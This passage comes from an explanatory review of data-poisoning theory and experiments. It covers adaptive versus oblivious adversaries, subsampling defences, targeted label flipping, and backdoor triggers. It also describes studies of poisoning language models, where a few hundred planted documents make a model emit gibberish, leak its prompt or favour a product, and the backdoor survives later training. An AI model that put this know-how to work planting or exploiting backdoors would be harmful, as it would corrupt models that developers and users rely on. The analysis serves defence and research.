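An attacker who sees the sample can exploit accidents in it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in effect a program that accepts a dataset only if the number of dog labels is a multiple of 100. If half of the pictures are dogs, an oblivious adversary can hardly affect the chance of acceptance in a large sample. An adaptive adversary can count the labels and change at most 50 of them to get whichever answer they want. They also cite a more practical case from other researchers. A method based on Lasso, a standard technique for selecting relevant variables, often picks the wrong variables when an adversary adds data after seeing the sample, but picks the right ones when the adversary has to commit in advance.

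Some learners need no protection. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that an algorithm that uses only statistics about the data behaves in nearly the same way against adaptive and oblivious adversaries. For all other algorithms, they proposed a simple defence called subsampling:

1. A learner that needs n examples asks for a much larger sample of N.
2. The adversary sees all N examples and corrupts some of them.
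3. The learner draws n examples at random from the corrupted sample and trains only on those.

The adversary has tailored the corruption to the large sample but cannot predict which examples the learner will keep. Suppose the adversary makes the number of dog labels in a sample of a million an exact multiple of 100. If the learner keeps a random 10,000 of those examples, the number of dog labels among them varies by about 50 either way, so the chance that it is a multiple of 100 is again roughly one in a hundred.

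Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that subsampling works when the adversary can only add examples, and conjectured that it works much more widely. Blanc and Valiant (2026) proved the general result in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

An adaptive adversary can still produce results that no oblivious adversary with a single fixed plan can. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the sample, an adaptive adversary can make it all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. A subsample of two is then always a matching pair, with heads and tails equally likely. Independent tosses from a fixed distribution can't produce this result, but an oblivious adversary who first picks "all heads" or "all tails" at random can. Blanc and Valiant proved that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary looks almost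 like an oblivious one who chooses a plan at random. A random choice among plans cannot do more damage on average than the worst single plan, so a learner that withstands every oblivious plan also withstands the adaptive adversary.

### What the equivalence covers and what it costs

The theorem applies to any corruption model that assigns a weight to each possible change to an example and limits the average weight per example. An infinite weight rules a change out. This covers replacing examples with anything, changing only labels, removing examples and adding them. With subsampling, nasty noise becomes equivalent to total-variation noise, and nasty classification noise to the agnostic model. Malicious noise, strong malicious noise and Huber contamination also become equivalent to one another. The theorem does not relate models that assign different weights, so it does not show that an attacker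 who rewrites pictures is equivalent to one who only flips labels.

Success can mean passing any yes-or-no test of the learner's output, as long as the test is fixed in advance. The test might be whether the error on clean pictures is below 5%, or whether the rule labels one particular wolf a dog. A guarantee about that wolf does not cover an attacker who picks a different target after seeing the sample.

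The proven cost in data is steep. Let γ be the largest acceptable change in the probability of passing the test, and let d be the number of forms an example can take after corruption, counting its original form. Up to a constant factor, a sufficient size for the larger sample is

N = n⁴ (ln d)² / γ⁴.

If the adversary can only flip yes-or-no labels, d is 2. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the formula then gives nearly 5 quadrillion examples. If the adversary can replace whole examples, d is the number of possible examples. For documents of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this raises (ln d)² from about 0.5 to about 130 million.

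A smaller sample may be enough in practice, since the formula is only an upper bound. Blanc and Valiant suggest trying subsampling even when it is unclear which corruption model applies. But some extra data is unavoidable. They describe an estimation task where roughly n examples are enough against an oblivious adversary who removes data, but roughly n² are needed against an adaptive one.

The equivalence can fail altogether when there are infinitely many possible examples. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied learners that estimate a whole distribution instead of a labelling rule. They found a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. This is consistent with the subsampling theorem, because the theorem requires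 more data as the number of possible examples grows.

An adaptive adversary also makes it harder to ensure a low probability of failure. Without corruption, a developer can train several rules on separate parts of the data and use a held-out part to find a good one. An adversary who sees everything can coordinate the corruption across all the parts, including the held-out one, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues give an example in which this standard method fails. They instead shuffle the data, train one rule on each part, and choose one of the rules at random for each new picture. With enough parts, the combined error is very likely to be close to the guaranteed average.

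### The price of choosing the wrong model

A developer who is right about what an attacker can change, but wrong about whether the attacker has seen the data, can keep the guarantee by collecting more data and subsampling it. Learners that use only statistics don't need to subsample. If any other learner trains on the full sample, a guarantee against an oblivious adversary does not cover one who has seen the data. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness if the learner can get the larger sample.

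A mistake about who picks the corrupted examples can be worse. If the guarantee holds for every distribution, the mistake adds at most about η to the error. If it holds for only one distribution but the learner discards contradictions, the tolerable corruption rate roughly halves. If neither condition is met, the guarantee may not hold at all. The halfspace algorithms that tolerate more malicious noise on well-behaved distributions may therefore suit a platform that assigns tasks to workers at random, but they need a separate proof for nasty noise before being used against a vendor's employee who can overwrite chosen records.

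Subsampling also leaves the corruption rate unchanged on average, but it reduces the number of poisoned documents. Keeping a random 1% of a corpus would leave two or three of 250 planted documents. An attacker who expects this can plant a hundred times as many.

### Where large-model training departs from the theorems

These theorems derive one guarantee from another, and large language models have no suitable guarantee to start from. They also assume that clean examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but web pages contain text copied from one another, and a single site can contribute thousands of related documents. The results on malicious and nasty noise assume two possible labels and measure average error, whereas a language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens and may be wrong only when a rare trigger appears. Subsampling requires far more data than the learner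 uses, so a developer who trains on all the available data cannot apply it.

The adversary in these theorems also acts only once, on one sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues distinguish this setting from online learning, where an adaptive adversary responds to the algorithm's past behaviour. An attacker who can query a released model may learn which poison worked and adjust the data he or she plants for the next version, even though subsampling hides which examples the learner will use.

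## The same number of wrong labels, placed at random or by choice

A guarantee proved for random flips can fail against an attacker who corrupts the same number of labels, because the attacker can concentrate them on one kind of example. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures labelled "dog" or "not a dog". Wolves appear in 200 of the pictures, and 200 of the labels are wrong. The corruption rate is 2% whether the wrong labels are scattered at random or all on the wolf pictures.

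### Two hundred flips in two places

If the 200 wrong labels are placed at random, about four land on wolves, and the other 196 wolves keep the label "not a dog". The perfect rule disagrees with the 200 wrong labels. A flawed rule that differs only in calling wolves dogs disagrees with 392 labels, made up of the 196 wrong labels on other animals and the 196 correct labels on wolves. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore picks the perfect rule. The flawed rule would have fewer disagreements only if at least 101 wrong labels landed on wolves, and the probability of that is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰.

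An attacker can instead flip the label of every wolf and leave the rest of the data unchanged. The perfect rule still fails to match 200 labels, but the flawed rule now matches them all, so the learner picks the flawed rule. On new pictures, that rule misclassifies every wolf and nothing else, for an overall error of 2%.

Correcting for noise does not help, because the correction never changes which rule appears to have the lower error. A learner that assumes random flips at a rate of 2% converts each rule's apparent error A into (A − 0.02)/0.96. With scattered flips, this gives the true errors, 0% for the perfect rule and 2% for the flawed one. With the flips on wolves, it gives 0% for the perfect rule and about −2.1% for the flawed one. A negative error rate is impossible, so it could serve as a warning, but only to a developer who learned the 2% from a source other than the labels.

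One such source is an audit in which experts recheck a random 1,000 labels. In either case, they should find about 20 wrong and estimate a flip rate of about 2%. They can distinguish the two cases by looking at the list of errors, because in the second case every one of them is a wolf.

Under random flips, a developer can also estimate the flip rate without an audit. Diochnos notes that if the class of rules contains a perfect one and there is enough data, the lowest rate at which any rule in the class disagrees with the labels is close to the flip rate. With scattered flips, the perfect rule has the lowest disagreement rate, and the estimate is about 2%. With the flips on wolves, the flawed rule agrees with every label, so the estimate is zero and the data look clean. The estimate would be 2% only if no rule in the class fit the false wolf labels, but a large neural network can usually represent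 such a rule. Angluin and Laird's method for finding a safe ceiling on the flip rate doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it tries 25%, then 37.5% and so on, and would stop at 25% in both.

### The example under each model

If an attacker flips only the labels of wolves, the errors fit neither random classification noise nor class-conditional noise. Under the Massart assumption, the chance of a flip can vary by picture but must stay below one half. If the attacker flips the labels of 99 of the 200 wolves, chosen at random, each wolf has a 49.5% chance of a wrong label, and the assumption barely holds. At 101 flips the chance is 50.5%, and the assumption fails. Those 101 labels are only about 1% of the data, so a low overall rate of wrong labels is not evidence that the Massart assumption holds.

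| Wrong labels | Perfect rule's disagreements | Flawed rule's disagreements | Wolves the learner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scattered at random | 200 | About 392 | None |
| 99 on wolves | 99 | 101 | None |
| 101 on wolves | 101 | 99 | All |
| 200 on wolves | 200 | 0 | All |

Diochnos proves that, for symmetric functions and a large enough sample, an attacker who can flip slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the labels can ensure that every rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels is wrong on at least a fraction ε of new examples.

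Hostile intent would not be enough without control over which labels are open to attack. In malicious classification noise, each label becomes available to the attacker with probability η, and the attacker may flip it or leave it. Diochnos reproduces Robert Sloan's theorem that the number of examples sufficient for random flips is also sufficient here. The proof starts from a sample in which the attacker flips every available label. Each time the attacker leaves a label alone instead, the perfect rule has one fewer disagreement with the sample, while any other rule has one fewer or one more. The perfect rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two. In the wolf example, this attacker would be able to flip the labels of about four wolves, far short of the 101 needed.

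The agnostic guarantee still holds in the wolf example, but it doesn't prevent the learner from misclassifying every wolf, because the flawed rule matches the corrupted labels perfectly. The limit on error against the true labels is 2η, as it is for nasty noise. That is 4% here, and the flawed rule's error is only 2%. The limit would have to be below 2% to rule out misclassifying every wolf, which requires a corruption rate below 1%.

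### Held-out data from the same source

Developers usually check a model on data they kept out of training. Suppose they set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures after the attacker has relabelled the wolves. About 40 of the 2,000 are wolves, all labelled "dog". The flawed rule scores 100% on this set and the perfect rule 98%, so the check favours the flawed rule. A larger held-out set would only make that result more certain. If the wrong labels are placed at random, the same check works, because the perfect rule scores about 98% and the flawed one about 96%.

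The practice is justified under mild noise. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is also the most accurate on true ones, provided that the noise depends only on the true class and the true label remains the most common one within each class. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports supporting experiments on standard image datasets with "typical noise models". The theorem does not apply to flips confined to wolves, because they depend on more than the true class.

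Even without an attacker, wrong labels in held-out data can make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compares two image classifiers on held-out data in which 40% of labels were wrong, with errors that depended on the image. The first scored 46.5% and the second 45.9%. On the true labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%.

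Testing the flawed rule on held-out pictures with trusted labels would reveal its errors, but those errors lower its overall accuracy only from 100% to 98%. A developer has to check the accuracy on wolves separately to see that it is zero.

### Experiments with trained classifiers

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, carried out a close equivalent of the wolf attack on a neural network that identifies vehicles by sound. The attack relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, or 0.5% of a dataset of about 9,600 clips. The network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in a clean test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. About 26% of the trucks in the training data had the wrong label, so a network can fail to recognise most examples of a rare class even when well under half of that class is mislabelled in training.

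The experiment was small, with one network design and three training runs. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips, so a network that labeled every clip "car" would have scored almost as well. Trucks made up 2.7%. If the clean network had classified most of them correctly, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by more than two points. Overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that the clean network classified few trucks correctly.

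Concentrating wrong labels in one subgroup also matters for simpler classifiers. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) compared an optimized attack with a crude one that adds wrongly labelled examples from a single subgroup. Against a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between classes, the optimized attack cut accuracy on one subgroup to 0%, and the crude attack cut it to 2.8% with the same number of examples. The crude attack became less effective as the subgroup grew, and much less effective when it was the entire population. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) applied the same crude method to images, text and tables.

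Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tested how much it matters which labels an attacker changes when the number of changes is fixed. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The simulated attacker could change only labels and wanted the network to call a truck a deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the picture. To choose which labels to change, Jha and colleagues trained models on pictures that contained the pattern, then searched for label changes that would push training on clean pictures in the same direction.

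| Labels flipped | How the attacker chose them | Patterned trucks classified as deer | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No attack | About 0% | 92.4% |
| 1,000 (2%) | Random trucks | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | Optimized | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 5,000 (10%) | Every truck | 94.9% | 83.0% |

With 1,000 flips, the optimized attack was six times as successful as the random one, but accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same after both. The comparison probably understates the gap between chosen flips and ordinary noise, because the random attack also relabelled only trucks, and always as deer. The optimized attack succeeded 81.2% of the time against one larger network and 48.0% against another, but only 21.2% of the time when the trigger was three altered pixels. SPECTRE, an existing defence that looks for outliers in a network's internal representations, removed the flipped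 examples. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies a similar attack with 1,500 flips against a defender who has no trusted labels and no sign that an attack took place.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They trained three classical models on 8,000 images from each set, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the images corrupted, and tested on 2,000 clean images. For label flipping, they chose images at random and gave each a random wrong label. The largest drop in accuracy was 7.05 percentage points, for logistic regression on MNIST at 20%. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

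For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of randomly chosen images and gave all of those images the same label. Between 96.7% and 100% of test images with the square then received that label, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points.

Khan and Abusaqer describe the first procedure as an attack, but a careless annotator who labeled a fifth of the images at random would do much the same damage. They did not test flips that an attacker had chosen to do harm. Both procedures picked the images by chance, so the choice of images does not explain the contrast. Random wrong labels are spread across the nine other classes, and their effects partly cancel out. The images with the square form a new subgroup in which every image has the same label, as in the wolf attack.

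### The claim that deep networks tolerate label noise

Deep networks can learn from data in which most labels are random, so randomly corrupting 2% of labels seems harmless. The best-known evidence is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network recognized 91% of MNIST digits. With ten, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five, on the much larger ImageNet photograph collection, the right answer was among a network's five best guesses for 70% of images (top-5 accuracy).

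In the MNIST experiment, about 89% of the labels were wrong, but the true label was still the most common one for every digit. A tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so each digit had its true label 10.9% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels 9.9% of the time. Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong classes, and the networks still performed well until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. The noise could depend on an image's class but not on anything else about the image. In the wolf attack, only 2% of all labels are wrong, but every wolf is mislabelled.

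The experiments also added noise without removing any correct labels, whereas an attacker who flips a label removes a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. They state that they modelled a random process, not an adversary.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%. The theorem applies only to symmetric noise, which spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes, so it does not cover errors concentrated on one kind of picture.

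Even honest annotators rarely spread their errors evenly across examples. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label errors in Clothing1M, a real-world set of clothing photographs, depend on the picture, and that noise-handling methods can do considerably worse on such errors. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found them the hardest type to learn from. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) warns that improvements measured on independent random flips may not carry over.

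A similar claim has been made about language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker rewards the answers it judges correct. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a checker that makes random mistakes. As long as the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, its mistakes slow learning but don't change the end result. If the reverse is true, training makes the model worse. The paper's experiments on Python tasks showed the same turning point. Since the analysis treats each problem separately, a checker that is reliable on average could still train a model to give wrong answers to one family of problems.

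Earlier experiments suggested that this kind of training works almost as well when every reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind that claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 8–10% lower on mathematics tests than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than the same model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

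Zhu and Kang also found human mistakes in 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Some methods for correcting noisy rewards assume independent errors at a known rate, but real errors depend on the question. When half of the mathematics answers were wrong, the best method that Zhu and Kang tested did about as well as ordinary training.

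## Hidden triggers and guarantees about average error

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of wolves, cats and foxes to the training data, all labelled "dog" and all with a small yellow sticker in one corner, and the model learns to call anything with the sticker a dog. Ordinary pictures almost never contain the sticker, so this backdoor barely changes the model's error rate on them. A standard guarantee, even one against nasty noise, limits only that error rate. A developer who suspects that wolves have the wrong labels can test the model on wolves, but can't test for the backdoor in the same way because only the attacker knows the trigger.

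### Why the average misses a trigger

Let q be the probability that a clean picture contains the trigger, and let e be the model's error rate on all other pictures. If the model is wrong about every picture with the trigger, its overall error rate is

q + (1 − q)e.

In the earlier attack on wolves, q was 2%, so a guarantee of less than 2% error would have ruled out total failure on wolves. If one picture in a billion has the sticker, the guaranteed error would have to be below one in a billion to rule out total failure on those pictures. If no clean picture has the sticker, q is zero, and even a guarantee of zero error puts no limit on what the model does with pictures that have it.

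The attacker doesn't have to wait for such pictures to turn up, and can put the sticker on any picture they want the model to misclassify. This changes the distribution of inputs, and the guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the clean examples. Held-out pictures with trusted labels would expose the attack on wolves, but they won't expose this one because none of them has the sticker.

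### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

In experiments published in October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed how small such an attack can be. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

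Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. In charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the final increase is about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the three larger ones, so the larger models were no harder to poison.

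The table puts the corruption rates from 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, into the error limits for malicious and nasty noise.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Corruption rate η | Malicious limit, η/(1 − η) | Nasty limit, 2η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
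| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

For the largest model, the nasty limit allows about one wrong token in 310,000. Suppose ordinary text contained the trigger once in a billion tokens, and each occurrence ruined the next 500. The backdoor would then add an error of 0.00005%, which is within both limits, even though it worked every time. This is only an illustration, because the limits assume that some rule in the class makes no mistakes, and no model predicts the next token perfectly. An agnostic guarantee drops that assumption but still averages over ordinary text, so it would not rule out the backdoor either.

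Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could test for it without first fine-tuning the model. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

### Counting poison instead of measuring its share

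Earlier experiments on pretraining usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that share would be 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, which nobody has tested, they would make up 0.000004% of the data.

Souly and colleagues ran several experiments that separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. When they halved or doubled the clean text for a model of fixed size, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mainly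 determined success. The same was true when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the attack to succeed.

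Needing only a few poisoned documents helps an attacker only if those documents reach the training data. Anthropic argues that getting them included is the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Whether the poison survives later training

Developers train a model further between pretraining and release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive those later stages. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

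Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested survival directly. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots in two steps, first training them on good replies and then on preference comparisons. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

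- After a trigger, the models wrote gibberish, in some cases for every prompt.
- After a trigger, the models repeated the text of their prompt, which could expose private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this worked better than a handwritten request for the same text.
- Without any trigger, the models shifted towards a chosen product or a false factual claim, such as California being larger than Texas.

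The fourth attack, which was meant to make the models obey harmful requests, failed even before the chatbot training. The models had not learned to give coherent answers to such requests, so the failure is not evidence that later training removes backdoors.

The gibberish attack also survived when Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoned share to 0.001%, or about a million tokens. It had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 100 and 250 documents, or 168,000 to 420,000 tokens. The two thresholds are similar when counted in tokens, although the studies used different poison and different measures of success.

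The product attack also evades a guarantee about average error, although it uses no trigger. Questions comparing two particular printers are so rare that a model could get all of them wrong without noticeably changing its average error.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed backdoors through a third training stage, reinforcement learning. With one of two poison designs, the attack's success rate in a 4-billion-parameter model was 1.1% after pretraining, 16.2% after training on example replies and 12.5% after reinforcement learning, though the last figure is uncertain (interval 1.9% to 22.4%). The final rate was 4.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In the two larger models, the backdoor was more effective after the later stages than before them. On a test of ordinary requests for shell commands, the models produced the attacker's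 output 0.0% of the time after every later stage.

### Spare capacity and the number of examples

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) partly explains the constant count. Suppose a linear rule scores each picture by adding up weighted features, one of which records whether the sticker is present. That feature is zero in every clean picture, so its weight never affects a clean picture's score. Only the poisoned pictures constrain the weight, no matter how many clean pictures are added. A learner that fits every training example has to give the sticker enough weight to override the shape of the ears and snout.

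Manoj and Blum call this freedom "memorization capacity". It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that rules in the class can label in any way while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data. They proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a learner that fits all its training data exactly when the capacity for inputs with an available trigger is at least one. The capacity is zero, for example, for linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin when clean data fill the whole convex region in which inputs can lie.

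When a backdoor is possible, a sufficient number of poisoned examples is, up to a constant factor,

m = (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε_adv.

Here ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination, which measures how flexible the class is. For d = 10, ε_adv = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 130. The formula does not depend on the number of clean examples.

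The theorem accounts for the results Souly and colleagues got when they changed the amount of clean text at a fixed model size. It doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough at every size, because the VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of parameters. For 13 billion parameters, the formula would give a number far above 250. This is consistent with their results because the formula gives a number that is sufficient, though fewer may be enough. The theorem also assumes that the learner fits every example perfectly, which language models do not do in pretraining.

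Manoj and Blum also describe a defence for a learner that knows the possible triggers in advance. The learner trains on the worst possible trigger for each example. With enough data, it either finds a rule that withstands all the possible triggers or detects that the training set is corrupt. However, the computation may be intractable.

### How strong the trigger has to be

Manoj and Blum showed how many poisoned examples are enough, but not how conspicuous the trigger must be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the trade-off between the two for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction η of one class, moves those points a distance α (the trigger's strength) in a chosen direction, and gives them the other class's label.

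They compared two learners. The first is a linear classifier, which stands in for a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. The poison tilts its boundary by an amount proportional to ηα. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α along the tilted direction, so its total effect is proportional to ηα². The second learner also has a feature that responds to the square of an input's position along the trigger direction, which stands in for a network that learns its own features. Training gives this feature a weight proportional to ηα², and the feature's response to the trigger is proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to ηα⁴. To keep the attack equally successful as η shrinks, the attacker needs

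α ∝ η^(−1/2) without feature learning,

α ∝ η^(−1/4) with feature learning.

If the attacker has 10,000 times less poison, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only ten times stronger in the second. In both cases, any change in clean accuracy is proportional to η², so at a corruption rate of 0.1% it is on the order of one in a million. The attack can't succeed every time, however strong the trigger. When clean accuracy is 93% and η is very small, it succeeds at most about 98.5% of the time.

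In experiments based on the MNIST digits, with η at 1% and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. The experiments covered values of η from 1% to 36%, the lowest of which is about 6,000 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter model.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism consistent with the constant count, but it does not predict a constant count. Under their formulas, a trigger of fixed strength needs a constant fraction of poison, so the count has to grow in proportion to the data. With a fixed count and 20 times as much data, the trigger would have to be about 2.1 times stronger with feature learning and 4.5 times stronger without it. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned document at every size.

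The result differs from Manoj and Blum's because clean points in Seddik and Seddik's model vary in every direction, including the trigger's. Putting weight on that direction therefore causes errors on clean points, and those errors count for more when clean points make up a larger share of the data. In the sticker example, clean pictures never vary in the trigger's direction, so putting weight on it causes no errors on them. A phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text seems closer to the sticker, though it is unclear what "strength" would mean for a phrase.

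Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about strong triggers in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They studied linear models in which the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. They fixed the trigger's strength at test time, since an attacker may be able to use only a small sticker on a real stop sign, and varied its strength in the training data. As the training strength increased, the attack's success rate rose and then fell. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model gives the trigger little weight, so the weaker trigger at test time has too little effect. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a stronger trigger never backfires this way because the attacker uses the same strength in training and at test time.

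Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 5% poison. They also proved that, for the squared loss, the most effective triggers lie in the direction where the clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula gives the same answer, although they state the opposite in their commentary. Flynn and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed poisoned fraction, so it does not explain the constant count either.

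### Guarantees for inputs the attacker chooses

Some learning theory does measure success on particular inputs. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) let the attacker see a test picture before choosing a fraction η of the training examples to replace. The learner doesn't know which picture the attacker has seen. Its error is the probability that the attacker could make it misclassify a random clean picture.

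If the class contains a perfect rule, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension. Under nasty noise without a known target, the limit was 2η for any class. The extra factor of d arises because the learner must protect every picture at once, while an attacker can use all of its allowed corruption against a different picture each time.

A learner can achieve this by splitting the data and taking a vote:

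1. It divides the n training examples into about 7ηn parts, each with about 1/(7η) examples.
2. It trains a separate rule on each part.
3. It labels a new picture by majority vote.

The attacker can corrupt at most ηn examples, and so at most one seventh of the parts. To change the result for a picture, the attacker also needs more than a third of all the rules to be wrong about it without any help. A rule trained on k clean examples has an error of roughly d/k, which is about 7dη here, so few pictures can have that many wrong votes.

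If the number of poisoned examples, m, stays fixed, η is m/n, so this learner's error is proportional to dm/n and shrinks as n increases. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning did not weaken as the data grew, but they trained one model on all the data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents by this method, a developer would have to train about 1,750 models, each on a separate small part of the corpus. For a class as flexible as a large neural network, dη may also be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

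The guarantee weakens further when no rule in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker with a small budget can then force any deterministic learner, on some distributions, to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule. They also measure error on a test picture that is drawn from the clean distribution before the attacker targets it. That distribution contains no pictures with the yellow sticker, so the bound does not cover backdoors. The vote can also certify a single prediction, including one about a picture with a sticker, but the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is right.

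Balcan and colleagues do guarantee correctness for any input. Their robustly-reliable learner gives each prediction with a corruption rate, and the prediction is correct as long as the true rule is in the learner's class and the attacker has corrupted no more than that share of the data. To label a picture, the learner finds the best rule that labels it a dog and the best rule that doesn't. Suppose that, on 1,000 training examples, the first makes 5 mistakes and the second makes 60. If the picture were not a dog, the true rule would disagree with at least 60 examples, so the attacker must have corrupted at least 60. The label "dog" is therefore guaranteed to be correct if the attacker corrupted at most 59 examples, or 5.9%. If the two rules make equally many mistakes, the learner abstains.

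To keep this guarantee, the learner must abstain on some inputs. Balcan and colleagues consider linear rules on data spread evenly over a ball in nine dimensions. With 1% of the data poisoned and a slack of 0.1%, the learner can give a guaranteed answer for just over 80% of inputs. In 100 dimensions, the same formula gives only about a third. They also proved that no other learner with this guarantee can answer more often on the same data.

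In the sticker example, this learner would abstain on many pictures with stickers even if nobody had poisoned the data. Clean pictures don't determine the sticker's weight, so two rules can fit all of them equally well and still disagree on pictures with the sticker. An attacker can use this spare capacity to plant a backdoor, and the learner can't rule one out because of it.

For very flexible classes, the problem extends to ordinary pictures. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2024) point out that the learner must abstain whenever two rules fit the training set perfectly but disagree about the new picture. A large neural network can usually fit its training set plus one more picture with either label, so a learner that uses such networks would abstain on almost every new picture. They define a modified guarantee under which the learner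 can still give useful answers in such cases.

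## Questions that match an attacker to a model

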